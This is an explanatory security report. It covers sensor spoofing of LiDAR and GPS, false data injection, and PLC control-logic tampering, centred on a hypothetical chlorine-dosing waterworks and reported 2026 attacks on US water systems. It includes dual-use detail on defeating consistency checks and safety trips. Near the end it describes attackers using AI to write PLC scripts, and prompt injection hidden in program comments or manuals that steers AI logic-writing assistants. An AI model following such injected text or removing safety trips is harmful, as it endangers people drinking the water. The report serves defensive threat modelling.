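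Removing points from a LiDAR's point cloud, the three-dimensional picture it builds up, is easier than adding them. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses that obscure the real echoes, which can make a pedestrian vanish from the point cloud. The attacker doesn't need to know the scan pattern, so randomizing the timing of the LiDAR's pulses doesn't prevent the attack.

An attacker may not need a laser to spoof LiDAR. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors costing about $60. If a mirror stands 6 m from the LiDAR and reflects its beam onto an object 4 m further on, the LiDAR places a phantom object 10 m away, directly behind the mirror. A mirror tilted to send the beam into the sky hides whatever stands behind it. In their tests with a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, the false points led to emergency braking.

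A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) points out that civilian GPS signals have lacked any authentication. An attacker can transmit stronger counterfeit signals that the receiver locks onto, and so control the position it calculates. A careful attacker first matches the genuine signals and then shifts the position slowly, so that no single reading looks wrong. The paper cites an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia from 2016 onwards.

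Sound can cause motion sensors to give false readings. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in drones and cars contain microscopic moving parts, whose movement is used to infer the vehicle's motion. Sound at those parts' natural frequency shakes them, and the sensor reports the shaking as vehicle motion. The same method can disrupt a camera's stabiliser and blur its pictures. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, doubt that these attacks are practical in most settings, because the attacker has to be close and well aligned, and background noise or a different mounting can spoil the effect.

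Electromagnetic interference enters a sensor through its wires and circuit tracks, which pick up radio energy as aerials do. This adds an unwanted voltage to the sensor's signal before the electronics turn it into a number. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this method against LiDAR, which earlier researchers had attacked mainly with lasers. They found that interference could get into the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, even though LiDAR devices undergo strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. Of these methods, interference seems the most relevant to a chlorine probe, which sends a weak electrical signal down a cable. However, none of these studies tested a chlorine probe, and good shielding might stop the interference.

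All these attackers work from outside the sensor, and most have to keep up the deception for as long as they want the effect. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't have to be sustained in this way, in which a modulated signal activates malware hidden inside a LiDAR. An owner who models only outside interference would miss this attack, because the malware enters through the supplier.

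### False data that fit the model

An obvious defence against false data injection is to check whether the measurements agree with one another. Electricity grid operators have long done this through state estimation. They collect more measurements than the calculation needs, work out the grid condition that best fits them, and look for measurements that don't fit.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) how an attacker who knows the grid model can get past this check. In the linear version of the model, the measurements are

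*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *x* is the unknown state of the grid, *H* describes how the lines connect and how easily each carries current, and *e* is measurement noise. The operator calculates a best-fitting state *x̂* and inspects the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between what the meters reported and what the model predicts. A large residual suggests bad data.

Suppose the attacker adds *Hc* to the measurements, where *c* is any change of state the attacker likes. The best-fitting state becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

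(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The residual is unchanged, so the attacker can make *c* as large as they like without making a residual check any more likely to raise an alarm.

In a small example grid, identical lines connect substations A, B and C in a triangle. In the linear model, the flow from A to C must equal the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The meters read 50 MW on A–C, 30 MW on A–B and 20 MW on B–C. If an attacker changes only the A–B reading to 40 MW, the readings no longer match, because 40 and 20 add up to 60, not 50. Changing the A–C reading to 60 MW as well removes the mismatch. The operator then sees two heavily loaded lines and no sign of an error, and might cut off customers to relieve a line that was never overloaded.

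Liu, Ning and Reiter also showed that, with *m* measurements and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always make an undetectable change. The triangle has three meters and two unknowns (the voltage angles at B and C, measured relative to A), so any two meters are enough. The waterworks has one unknown, the chlorine concentration, and one sensor that measures it. By the same formula, the attacker needs to control only that sensor, since there is no other reading to compare it with.

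The attack requires knowledge of *H*, which changes whenever the operator switches a line in or out. But an attacker who knows *H* can set each false measurement exactly and keep several consistent with one another, whereas someone aiming a laser or loudspeaker at a sensor can cause only a rough error, which may be intermittent. Signing the measurements would expose changes made to them on the network, but not spoofing of the sensor.

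### When a false reading causes harm

Many spoofing experiments stop once the sensor or the detection software has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers to find out what has to happen next. They drew the attacks as System Error Propagation Graphs, which start from a physical attack, pass through the errors it causes in the software and end in a physical event such as a crash. Each error has attributes, including how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuous it is and how close to the vehicle it appears. Each arrow between errors has a condition attached, so the graph, unlike an attack tree, records whether an error was precise, lasting or close enough to cause the next one.

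Zhang and colleagues' main example is a ghost vehicle, a car that exists only in the LiDAR's point cloud. The attacker wants a self-driving car to brake hard for it. In the direct version of the attack, the phantom appears just in front of the car, the detector reports an obstacle and the planner brakes. The phantom must be close for the planner to brake, and the attack tends to fail here because a real car a few metres away returns a dense cloud of points that is difficult to imitate. Zhang and colleagues judge that spoofing anything within 5 m of a modern sensor remains difficult.

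An attacker can also make a car brake for a close-range obstacle without spoofing one at close range. The attacker places a moving phantom at middle distance and keeps it there over many scans. The tracking software links the detections into one moving vehicle, and the prediction software extends its path. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the phantom, 25 m ahead, appears to move at 5 m/s in the same direction, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. The software therefore predicts that the phantom will be 5 m from the bumper in two seconds, and the planner brakes hard.

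This route is plausible, but no study in the review had demonstrated the full attack on a road. Zhang and colleagues say that existing techniques can sustain a phantom for long enough, but elsewhere they say that combined attacks of this kind need high precision and continuity, and they leave open whether they are feasible. Production software can also interrupt the attack in ways that a laboratory setup wouldn't reveal. Baidu's Apollo driving system, for example, smooths objects' paths before making predictions, and it may not predict at all for an object moving too slowly.

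Small errors can still have large effects on later processing. In one trial on recorded driving data, an error of less than a metre in the car's own position led the prediction software to expect another vehicle to accelerate towards it. In another, delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a detector miss a vehicle only 10 m ahead. These are single examples and don't show how often such failures would occur.

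The graphs rest on expert judgement. Fifteen specialists each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy. Only 53% were satisfied with how it represented uncertainty. Graphs like these are useful for listing conditions to check but unreliable for estimating probabilities.

The waterworks has a much shorter chain, with no tracking or prediction software. But at a set-point of 1.2 mg/L, the error has to exceed 2.8 mg/L, and it must also last because the tank takes time to respond. If the pump can raise the concentration by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute, going from 1.2 to 4.0 mg/L takes at least 56 minutes.

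The last part is the most demanding. While the true concentration climbs from 3.0 to 4.0 mg/L, the PLC takes about 20 readings, and a single truthful one activates the trip. If the trip then holds until an operator resets it, all 20 readings must be false. An attack that works on 90% of readings, independently each time, gets through 20 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 98% per reading the figure is 67%. An impressive success rate for one reading can therefore be a mediocre one for the loss. (This offers no protection against false data injection, which can change every reading.)

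### Simulated attacks and moving cars

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a LiDAR benchmark unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, provides the largest comparison of how often false points mislead detectors. It contains more than 460,000 point clouds, made by altering recordings of 195 real drives. Six of its twelve versions add a phantom vehicle, and the other six delete most or all of the points in a sector around a real one. The attacks switch on and off every 32 scans, or roughly 3.2 seconds.

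They ran nine detectors on it. An injection counts as successful if the detector draws a box that closely matches the phantom, and a removal counts as successful if no box closely matches the hidden vehicle. The table gives results for the densest phantom (500 to 1,000 points) at a fixed place on the road, and for removal sectors 20° and 60° wide. The clean score is a standard measure of accuracy without an attack, and higher is better.

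| Detector | Scans used at once | Clean score | Phantom accepted | Vehicle hidden, 20° | Vehicle hidden, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1, plus camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
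| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The number of scans a detector combines seems to explain its results under attack better than its clean score does. All four detectors that combine several scans do worse against phantoms than all five that use a single scan, and better against 60° removal. The developers conclude that detectors with better clean scores resist removal better but are easier to fool with phantoms. This is broadly right, but two detectors fit it poorly. DSVT scores nearly as well as the best detectors on clean data, yet its results under attack resemble those of the other single-scan detectors. CenterPoint-4f has a modest clean score but accepts phantoms much more often than any single-scan detector. With only nine detectors, some closely related, neither explanation is secure.

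The developers suspect that a common training practice is to blame. Engineers often paste copies of vehicles into training scenes so that the detector sees more examples, and a pasted vehicle looks a lot like an injected one. To test whether memory was the cause, the developers gave PHiM a module that stores which parts of the scene were occupied. With the module, PHiM missed real vehicles slightly less often under attack, but it accepted phantoms more often in most settings, for example 30% instead of 24% at medium density on a fixed spot. This result is consistent with their suspicion about training, but a direct test would require a detector trained without pasted vehicles.

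A detector that does well in ordinary tests may be the worse choice where phantoms are the main threat, so a buyer has to ask about both kinds of attack.

The benchmark is entirely simulated, and its developers say that tests with real spoofing hardware still have to confirm the ranking. It is cautious in some respects, since its densest phantom has far fewer points than the 16,000 they credit *PhantomLiDAR* with injecting. The removal figures, however, may overstate what an attacker can do, because they come from Sato and colleagues' measurements of the more vulnerable of two commercial LiDAR models. An attacker could remove 90% of the points across a 60° sector on that model, compared with 38% on the other.

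Sato and colleagues also tested their equipment on a private road and presented the results in 2025. A car with a roof-mounted LiDAR drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, while a roadside device tracked the LiDAR from up to 110 m away and attacked it to hide the pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the attack worked at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is about the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Within 20 m, the success rate fell to 85%.

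Results were weaker against a LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting, which accepts an echo only if it matches a pattern in the outgoing pulses. The improved attack hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 m, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 m. The 50% figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases at that distance with no attack. If every miss counts as a success, the attack added nothing there.

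A human drove the car in the fast tests. The tests with driving software in control were much slower, limited by site safety and the length of the track. At 5 km/h, an experimental vehicle running Autoware stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car without the attack, but hit the car when attacked. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a ghost wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Sato and colleagues think it very likely that the same would happen to a self-driving car at high speed. This is credible because they have shown that the attack works at high speed and that it fools driving software at low speed, but nobody has yet tested it successfully against driving software at high speed.

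Their injection tests also bear on the ghost vehicle. At 60 km/h, the attack placed about 1,000 points on a phantom wall 20 to 30 m ahead but only 410 within 10 m, in keeping with the view that close-range spoofing is hard. But a fast car already has to brake for a wall at 20 m. How close a phantom needs to be depends on speed, and on a fast road the direct route may be open after all. (The LiDAR in this test was an older type with a predictable scan pattern.)

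### Whether combining sensors solves the problem

The usual defence against spoofing is sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. If the LiDAR misses a pedestrian, the camera should still detect them. Fusion makes attacks harder, but how much harder is largely unknown. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in Zhang and colleagues' review, researchers had tested only four against a system that used fusion.

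The most thorough of these tests is FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues describe in *Drift with Devil*. Their main target was the positioning software in Apollo, which combines satellite navigation, LiDAR and motion sensors in a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the car's position *x* from its motion and corrects it with a new measurement *z*. For a single coordinate, the corrected position is

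*x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), with *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the variance (the uncertainty) of the prediction and *R* that of the measurement. The more uncertain the prediction, the more the measurement counts. The filter also applies an outlier test. It rejects or discounts a measurement if (*z* − *x*)²/(*P* + *R*) is above a threshold, usually 3.841.

Suppose *P* and *R* are both 0.01 m². The largest gap that passes the test is 0.28 m, and *K* is 0.5, so one false satellite position can move the estimate by at most 0.14 m. Then the car enters a stretch where the LiDAR has trouble matching its surroundings to the map, and *P* rises to 0.09 m². The largest gap that passes is now 0.62 m, and *K* is 0.9, so one false position can move the estimate by up to 0.56 m, four times as far. If the false positions continue, the estimate drifts so far that the filter rejects the correct LiDAR position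 as an outlier. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

In an analysis of one real drive, 71% of even the strongest possible attacks shifted the car's position estimate by less than 50 cm. That is too little to send the car off the road, which takes more than 90 cm, or into oncoming traffic, which takes about 2.4 m. But an attacker can follow the car and wait until the estimate is easier to shift. Across six recorded drives, attacks lasting up to two minutes succeeded at least 97% of the time when the goal was to force the car off the road and 91.3% when it was to move the car into the wrong lane.

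Those headline figures are for an attacker who has found the best settings for each drive. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings in advance, which is closer to what a real attacker could do, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. All the results come from recordings, though simulating the car's steering response changed them by less than four percentage points. The rates are high enough to show that fusion alone does not defeat satellite spoofing.

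Later work has not solved this problem. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) studied attacks on fused positioning in cars that were cruising, pulling away from a standstill or turning. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a skilled spoofer can get past fusion filters entirely by making the false route agree with the car's real movements and the road network. As with the grid, a consistency check can't catch false data that are consistent. The attack is harder here, though, because the attacker often needs to know the car's position, route and destination.

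Results for object detection are similar. LoGoNet, the only detector in the ATLAS LiDAR benchmark that also uses a camera, detected the densest roadside phantoms as real objects 37% of the time, slightly more often than the basic LiDAR-only CenterPoint. It missed every vehicle when the attack covered 20°. The simulated attacks did not alter the camera images in either case. One detector is not enough to settle the matter, but the result shows that adding a sensor achieves little if the software relies mainly on another one.

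A threat model for a fused system should therefore cover how the system responds when its sensors disagree. Suppose the waterworks has a second chlorine sensor beside the first. The water contains 3.5 mg/L, but the attacker holds the first sensor's reading at 0.9 mg/L while the second reads correctly. If the PLC averages the two readings, it gets 2.2 mg/L, which is below the trip setting of 3.0 mg/L, so the pump keeps running. With the same two sensors, a trip that uses the higher reading would stop the pump.

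### Defences at the sensor and their costs

The sensor itself is the earliest place to stop a false reading. A LiDAR that uses fingerprinting typically sends each pulse as a pair with a randomly chosen gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap. An attacker can defeat this by sending so many pulses that some pair matches by chance. For example, if a random pair has a 1 in 20 chance of matching and 100 independent pairs arrive during one measurement, at least one will match about 99% of the time.

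Nonaka and colleagues designed a chip that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. Both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same factor, so the ratio of their strengths does not change. If a random pair has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the ratio as well, its overall chance of a match falls to 1 in 200, and 100 pairs have only a 39% chance of producing at least one match. In their experiment, with a pedestrian 40 m away, the LiDAR kept 73% of its measurements under attack with the defence and none without it.

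That is a promising result for a prototype. The researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and checked the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet carried out the whole process in real time. They worked indoors, tested only one kind of attack and still lost 27% of the measurements. They also note that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence. Mirrors probably would too, because they reflect the LiDAR's genuine light.

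Stronger fingerprints also have physical drawbacks. Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, and that using power for authentication reduces the range.

Checking the point cloud later takes fewer resources but recovers less. Sato and colleagues expect software to recognise a flooding attack fairly easily from its scattered points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) says that attack points and real ones are statistically indistinguishable in the point cloud. Both can be true if software can detect an attack but can't tell which points are real. In that case, a car could respond by slowing down but still couldn't locate a pedestrian.

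Inertial cross-checks use sensors that most vehicles already have. A laser can't affect an accelerometer or a wheel counter at a distance the way it affects a LiDAR, so a sudden disagreement between these sensors and the LiDAR is suspicious. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents both an attack and a defence. The attack targets SLAM, software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive LiDAR scans while it builds a map. Injecting a false wall that moved back and forth caused position errors of at least 3 m in 87.2% of simulated trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Indoors, with a real laser and a small sensor rig, the attack's success rate was close to 100%.

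Nagata and colleagues' defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the vehicle's direction and speed as measured by the LiDAR and by the inertial sensors. It raises an alarm when the weighted sum of the two differences passes a threshold. The vehicle then navigates by its inertial sensors alone until the attack ends, and restarts the SLAM software. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system caught 97% of the spoofing errors. The test courses were different from the one used for tuning, which is reassuring, but Nagata and colleagues say that choosing the weights is hard when the route isn't known in advance. The simulated vehicles were also attacked often, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct on ordinary roads, where attacks are rarer.

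Inertial navigation also becomes less accurate with distance. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the car ends up about 1.7 m to the side after 100 m. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that a sideways error of 0.29 m can be enough to leave a lane on an ordinary road. A car with a one-degree heading error would drift that far in 17 m, or one second at 60 km/h. The cross-check therefore gives the car time to slow down and stop, but does not let it carry on driving through an attack.

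Slow attacks are harder to catch because the disagreement builds up in steps that each look like noise. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tracks how the gap between movement measured by satellite and by onboard sensors develops over time. Its method detected both attacks in one dataset within four measurements, but two attacks are too few to support much confidence. Receivers with several antennas can instead check whether signals arrive from the satellites' expected directions, but many vehicles don't have this special hardware. Another option is to use a different kind of sensor. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues) uses lane markings in camera images to detect and correct sideways drift.

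Combining sensors that respond differently to interference can make it harder to deceive them all at once. Some drone flight controllers carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so that one tone can't disturb them all. A waterworks could pair its electrochemical chlorine probe with an analyser that adds a reagent to a water sample and measures the colour. Interference that shifts the probe's signal would be unlikely to shift the colour measurement by the same amount, unless the two instruments share a cable, power supply or sampling pipe through which an attacker may be able to deceive both.

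A second instrument has drawbacks. The analyser needs reagents and maintenance, and may report only every few minutes. Because the trip uses the higher of the two readings, either instrument can stop the dosing. If each produces one false high reading a year, the plant gets two needless shutdowns instead of one. An attacker who can raise either reading can also leave the water with too little chlorine. These drawbacks are worth accepting to prevent the loss in the example, but the owner has to analyse under-dosing separately before accepting them.

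## Control-logic tampering

A second chlorine instrument protects the waterworks only if the PLC acts on its readings. Someone who can rewrite the control logic can make the PLC ignore both instruments, which will keep measuring correctly while the water becomes dangerous. Most of what researchers know about sensor spoofing comes from experiments, but intruders have tampered with control logic in practice, altering the logic of working controllers in the United States in 2026.

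### The scan cycle and what an intruder can change

A PLC repeats the same steps, called a scan cycle, for as long as it has power. In each cycle, it copies the sensors' signals into memory, runs its control logic on those stored values and sends the results to the actuators. It also handles communications, such as sending readings to the operator display. Many PLCs complete a cycle in milliseconds, but the waterworks' PLC needs to act only once a minute because the water in a tank changes slowly.

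At the waterworks, the PLC calculates the dose and checks the trip in the same cycle. If the reading has reached 3.0 mg/L, the PLC stops the pump regardless of the calculated dose. Engineers often write such rules in ladder logic, a graphical notation modelled on relay wiring diagrams, where each rung gives the conditions for an action.

An intruder with full access to the PLC can interfere at several points in this cycle.

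| What the intruder changes | Effect at the waterworks | Enough to cause the loss alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Control logic | The PLC overdoses and the trip no longer works | Yes |
| A reusable code block | Every part of the program that uses the block goes wrong | Yes, if dosing and the trip both use it |
| The set-point in the PLC's memory | The PLC aims for 5.0 mg/L, for example | No, the trip stops dosing at 3.0 mg/L |
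| An alarm limit | Operators get no warning of high chlorine | No |
| The values on the operator display | Operators see a normal reading or a false shortage | No, unless an operator responds by adding chlorine by hand |

Reusable code blocks deserve particular attention because engineers write a block once and use it wherever the program needs it, so one change affects every use. Suppose the waterworks has a block that converts the chlorine probe's electrical signal into mg/L, and an intruder changes it to report a quarter of the true value. The PLC holds the reading at 1.2 mg/L, so the actual chlorine concentration settles at 4.8 mg/L. The trip uses the same block and won't stop the pump until the concentration reaches 12 mg/L. An engineer who opens the main program will find the dosing rule and the trip unchanged, including the trip's limit of 3.0 mg/L.

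### Why false displays make tampering worse

If an intruder changes only the logic, operators can still notice the tampering on the display. The pump needs 56 minutes to raise the chlorine in the water from 1.2 to 4.0 mg/L, and for the last 40 of those minutes the display shows more chlorine than the cloud model is ever allowed to request. An operator who looks at the screen every half hour will see this before the chlorine reaches 4.0 mg/L.

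If the intruder also falsifies the display, the first true measurement may be a hand sample. If staff take one every eight hours and the tampering begins just after a sample, customers could receive water above 4.0 mg/L for about seven hours before anybody knows. Concealment can prolong the loss, so that more people drink the water, but it doesn't appear in the waterworks' minimal cut sets because the altered project file is enough to cause the loss.

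Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant run in ways that damaged them, while replaying recordings of normal readings so that nothing looked wrong. It also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the PLC's program on an infected computer. An engineer who compares the running logic with a trusted copy therefore needs to use a computer that the intruder hasn't compromised.

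In the Triton attack, discovered in 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried to put their own code into the safety controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Some of these controllers detected a fault and stopped the process, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. The intruders had to attack the safety controllers separately because the plant had dedicated ones, whereas the waterworks keeps the trip and the dosing program in the same project file.

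### The 2026 campaign

CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 PLCs in a campaign that began in November 2023, according to joint advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. The group replaced the PLCs' control logic with its own code. Those attacks were easy to notice because the group was known for displaying an ideological message across the operator's screen (IntelFusions, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs*, 2026).

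On 7 April 2026, the FBI, CISA and four other agencies warned in advisory AA26-097A that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting PLCs in local government, water and energy since at least March. The April version described intruders copying project files from Rockwell Automation controllers and falsifying data on operator displays. By the 22 July update, the agencies had also reported altered and deleted control logic, and attempts by the group to target Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers.

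The intruders rented servers abroad and used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs that were poorly configured and reachable from the internet, much as an engineer servicing a remote pumping station would. IntelFusions reports that the group needed no custom malware and that its traffic could resemble authorised engineering work, so antivirus software would have had little to detect.

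Once connected, they copied the project file. The file is useful to an attacker because it shows what each signal means, where the limits are and which rungs stop the equipment. It also gives the attacker a working program to edit. Writing a new one is harder, and mistakes in it would probably disturb the process enough for operators to notice.

At one victim, the FBI found a replacement project file in which the intruders had kept the plant's normal operating logic but added logic that overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. More generally, according to AA26-097A, the intruders' changes switched off important alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become dangerous without warning to the operators. AA26-097A does not identify the plants that lost these protections or give their number.

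On an ordinary day, an equivalent file at the waterworks would hold the chlorine at 1.2 mg/L and accept set-points from the cloud. An operator who watched it for a week might see nothing wrong. The missing trip would matter only when something else raised the chlorine, whether a fault, a later command from the intruder or an honest mistake.

These changes could have caused more damage than was confirmed. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, and no injuries. The intruders may have meant only to disrupt, or someone may have found the changes in time, but the advisory doesn't contain enough detail to tell.

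The preparation took much longer than the attacks. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, examines the servers behind the campaign, and ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises the findings. CyberAv3ngers used more than 65 hosts between January 2025 and July 2026, and had held one address since January 2024. On one day in November 2025, it sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations in a random pattern that would avoid triggering scan alarms. Its targets included the UK energy sector.

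Tools for another family of industrial equipment appeared on one server every month from March to June 2026, so owners have little reason to feel safe because the advisory doesn't name their brand. According to ThreatRoundup, Siemens, which worked with Unit 42, found no previously unknown vulnerabilities in its products and attributed the problem to exposure and configuration.

### The July attacks on water systems

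A cruder wave of attacks began a few days after the July update. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued with the Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, warned that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The intruders changed the PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords. Operators could no longer see what the equipment was doing or, in some cases, control it.

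The physical effects included flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation but didn't say where. Effects were milder elsewhere. Minnesota officials reported attacks on more than 30 water systems but didn't ask residents to change their drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). In AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026), an official says all nine affected systems in Michigan were operating safely.

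CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) points out that this isn't a count of successful breaches. There was no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

The FBI says the harm to each utility depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, the model of PLC, the job it supported and whether staff could take over by hand. It also noted that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways. An intruder who works out how to get into one of these networks may be able to get into the others.

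A lockout of this kind at the waterworks would not by itself send out water above 4.0 mg/L. The PLC would probably keep running its existing logic, with the last set-point it received and a working trip, but would not receive new values from the cloud model. The owner also has to prevent other losses, such as supplying no water at all. On the public evidence, the lockouts did more physical damage than the careful rewriting of logic. The lockouts were easy to spot, but at least one organisation also found altered project files, after noticing that the ladder logic differed across several of its sites. Other victims may have changed their passwords back without checking for altered files.

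### Attack scripts written with AI

In August, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to generate scripts from public information about the controllers. The scripts used an openly available programming library, were disguised as monitoring tools and could read and write a PLC's memory, configuration and ladder logic. The targeted PLCs included safety controllers, the kind of device that Triton was built to attack.

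The agencies think the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They report that the attackers read and wrote data on controllers, but do not report that this shut down or damaged any plant.

They also judge that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack tools. They give no measurements, but the judgement is easy to believe, since combining a public library with public documentation is routine work for a current model. AI made the attack easier to prepare but didn't provide a new way into the PLC. The scripts still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and controllers that the attackers could reach.

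One assumption in the waterworks' threat model is that altering a project file takes someone with the skill to write control logic. Language models weaken that assumption because they can explain an unfamiliar program and draft a change to it. None of the government notices reports that the 2026 intruders used AI in this way, but an owner who rated the attack as unlikely because few people know an old controller should reconsider that rating.

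### Confirmed effects and suspected culprits

News reports have tended to run these events together. The evidence for who was responsible is much stronger for some than for others.

| Activity | What the agencies confirmed | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| PLC attacks from November 2023 | At least 75 devices compromised, control logic replaced | US agencies name CyberAv3ngers |
| Campaign in AA26-097A, from March 2026 or earlier | Project files copied and altered, displays falsified, shutdown and alarm logic disabled | US agencies assess that the group is Iranian-affiliated; Unit 42 names CyberAv3ngers |
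| Attacks on water systems from 27 July 2026 | Operators locked out, pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices | None from the US government by late August |
| Activity against Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | Reconnaissance, AI-generated scripts, data read and written | No group named |

Many people suspected Iran of the July attacks too. MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems* mentions media reports citing officials who suspected Iran, and *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes Iran-linked groups as the suspects. The timing fits, and the attackers got in through exposed PLCs in both campaigns. But one campaign involved quiet edits to logic and the other conspicuous lockouts, and the July attackers hit older Rockwell models that AA26-097A doesn't list. eSecurity Planet also notes that CISA's count for the month doesn't establish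 that a single group was behind every incident.

For the waterworks, how the attack was carried out matters more than who did it, because an exposed PLC needs the same protection whether Iran or someone else is scanning for it. Identifying the attackers is more useful for judging their intent and whether they are likely to come back.

### What a tampered controller means for AI

None of the government notices mentions an AI component at any victim, though they describe the victims' equipment only briefly and some may have had one. The attacks are evidence about PLCs, not about AI-run plants. They matter for AI because, at the waterworks, every reading the cloud model receives and every set-point it sends back passes through the PLC.

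The altered code block reports a quarter of the true chlorine, so the cloud model receives 1.2 mg/L when the water contains 4.8. A more accurate model would do no better, because 1.2 mg/L is a normal reading for a healthy tank. Asking the same model to flag unusual readings would not be a reliable safeguard either, because it would be checking numbers from the intruder's code. If the intruder replays recorded normal readings, as Stuxnet did, they will match the normal pattern the model has learned.

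Tampered PLC logic can also ignore the model's commands. Suppose an operator becomes suspicious and has the cloud service send the lowest permitted set-point, 0.5 mg/L. The tampered logic can confirm that it has received the value, show it on the display and keep dosing as before. A confirmation from the PLC is therefore weak evidence that a command took effect. Because the commands seem to do nothing, the operator may well blame the cloud service and lose hours contacting its provider.

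After engineers restore tampered control logic, the plant's archive can still contain days or months of false readings, and the cloud provider may train its next model on them. Whoever cleans up the PLC should also mark the affected period in the archive, starting from the earliest date the tampering could have begun.

### AI that writes control logic

Makers of automation software now offer AI assistants that draft control logic from written requests, explain old programs and convert them for newer controllers. These assistants are attractive to a plant with a decade-old program whose writers have all left. They also give an attacker another way to alter a project file, which is one of the single steps that can lead to the loss at the waterworks.

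An assistant that an engineer opens only twice a year can produce a project file that lacks both the PLC's limit and the trip. These protections constrain the cloud model that sets the chlorine target, which sends commands day and night. The assistant may therefore be more dangerous than the cloud model, but a threat model that lists only the AI in the control loop will leave the assistant out.

An attacker who corrupted the assistant at its provider could reach many plants at once. An attacker could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a comment in an old program or in a supplier's manual. The assistant may also send the project file to its provider's servers, and a thief who broke into them would get the same information that the 2026 intruders had to copy from one PLC after another. These possibilities follow from how the tools work, but none of the notices about the 2026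 attacks reports an example.

An assistant can cause harm without an attacker. If it is asked to tidy the dosing program, it might merge two rungs and accidentally remove the condition that stops the pump at 3.0 mg/L. The edited program may be neater than the original and work correctly under normal conditions, much like the malicious file that the FBI found.

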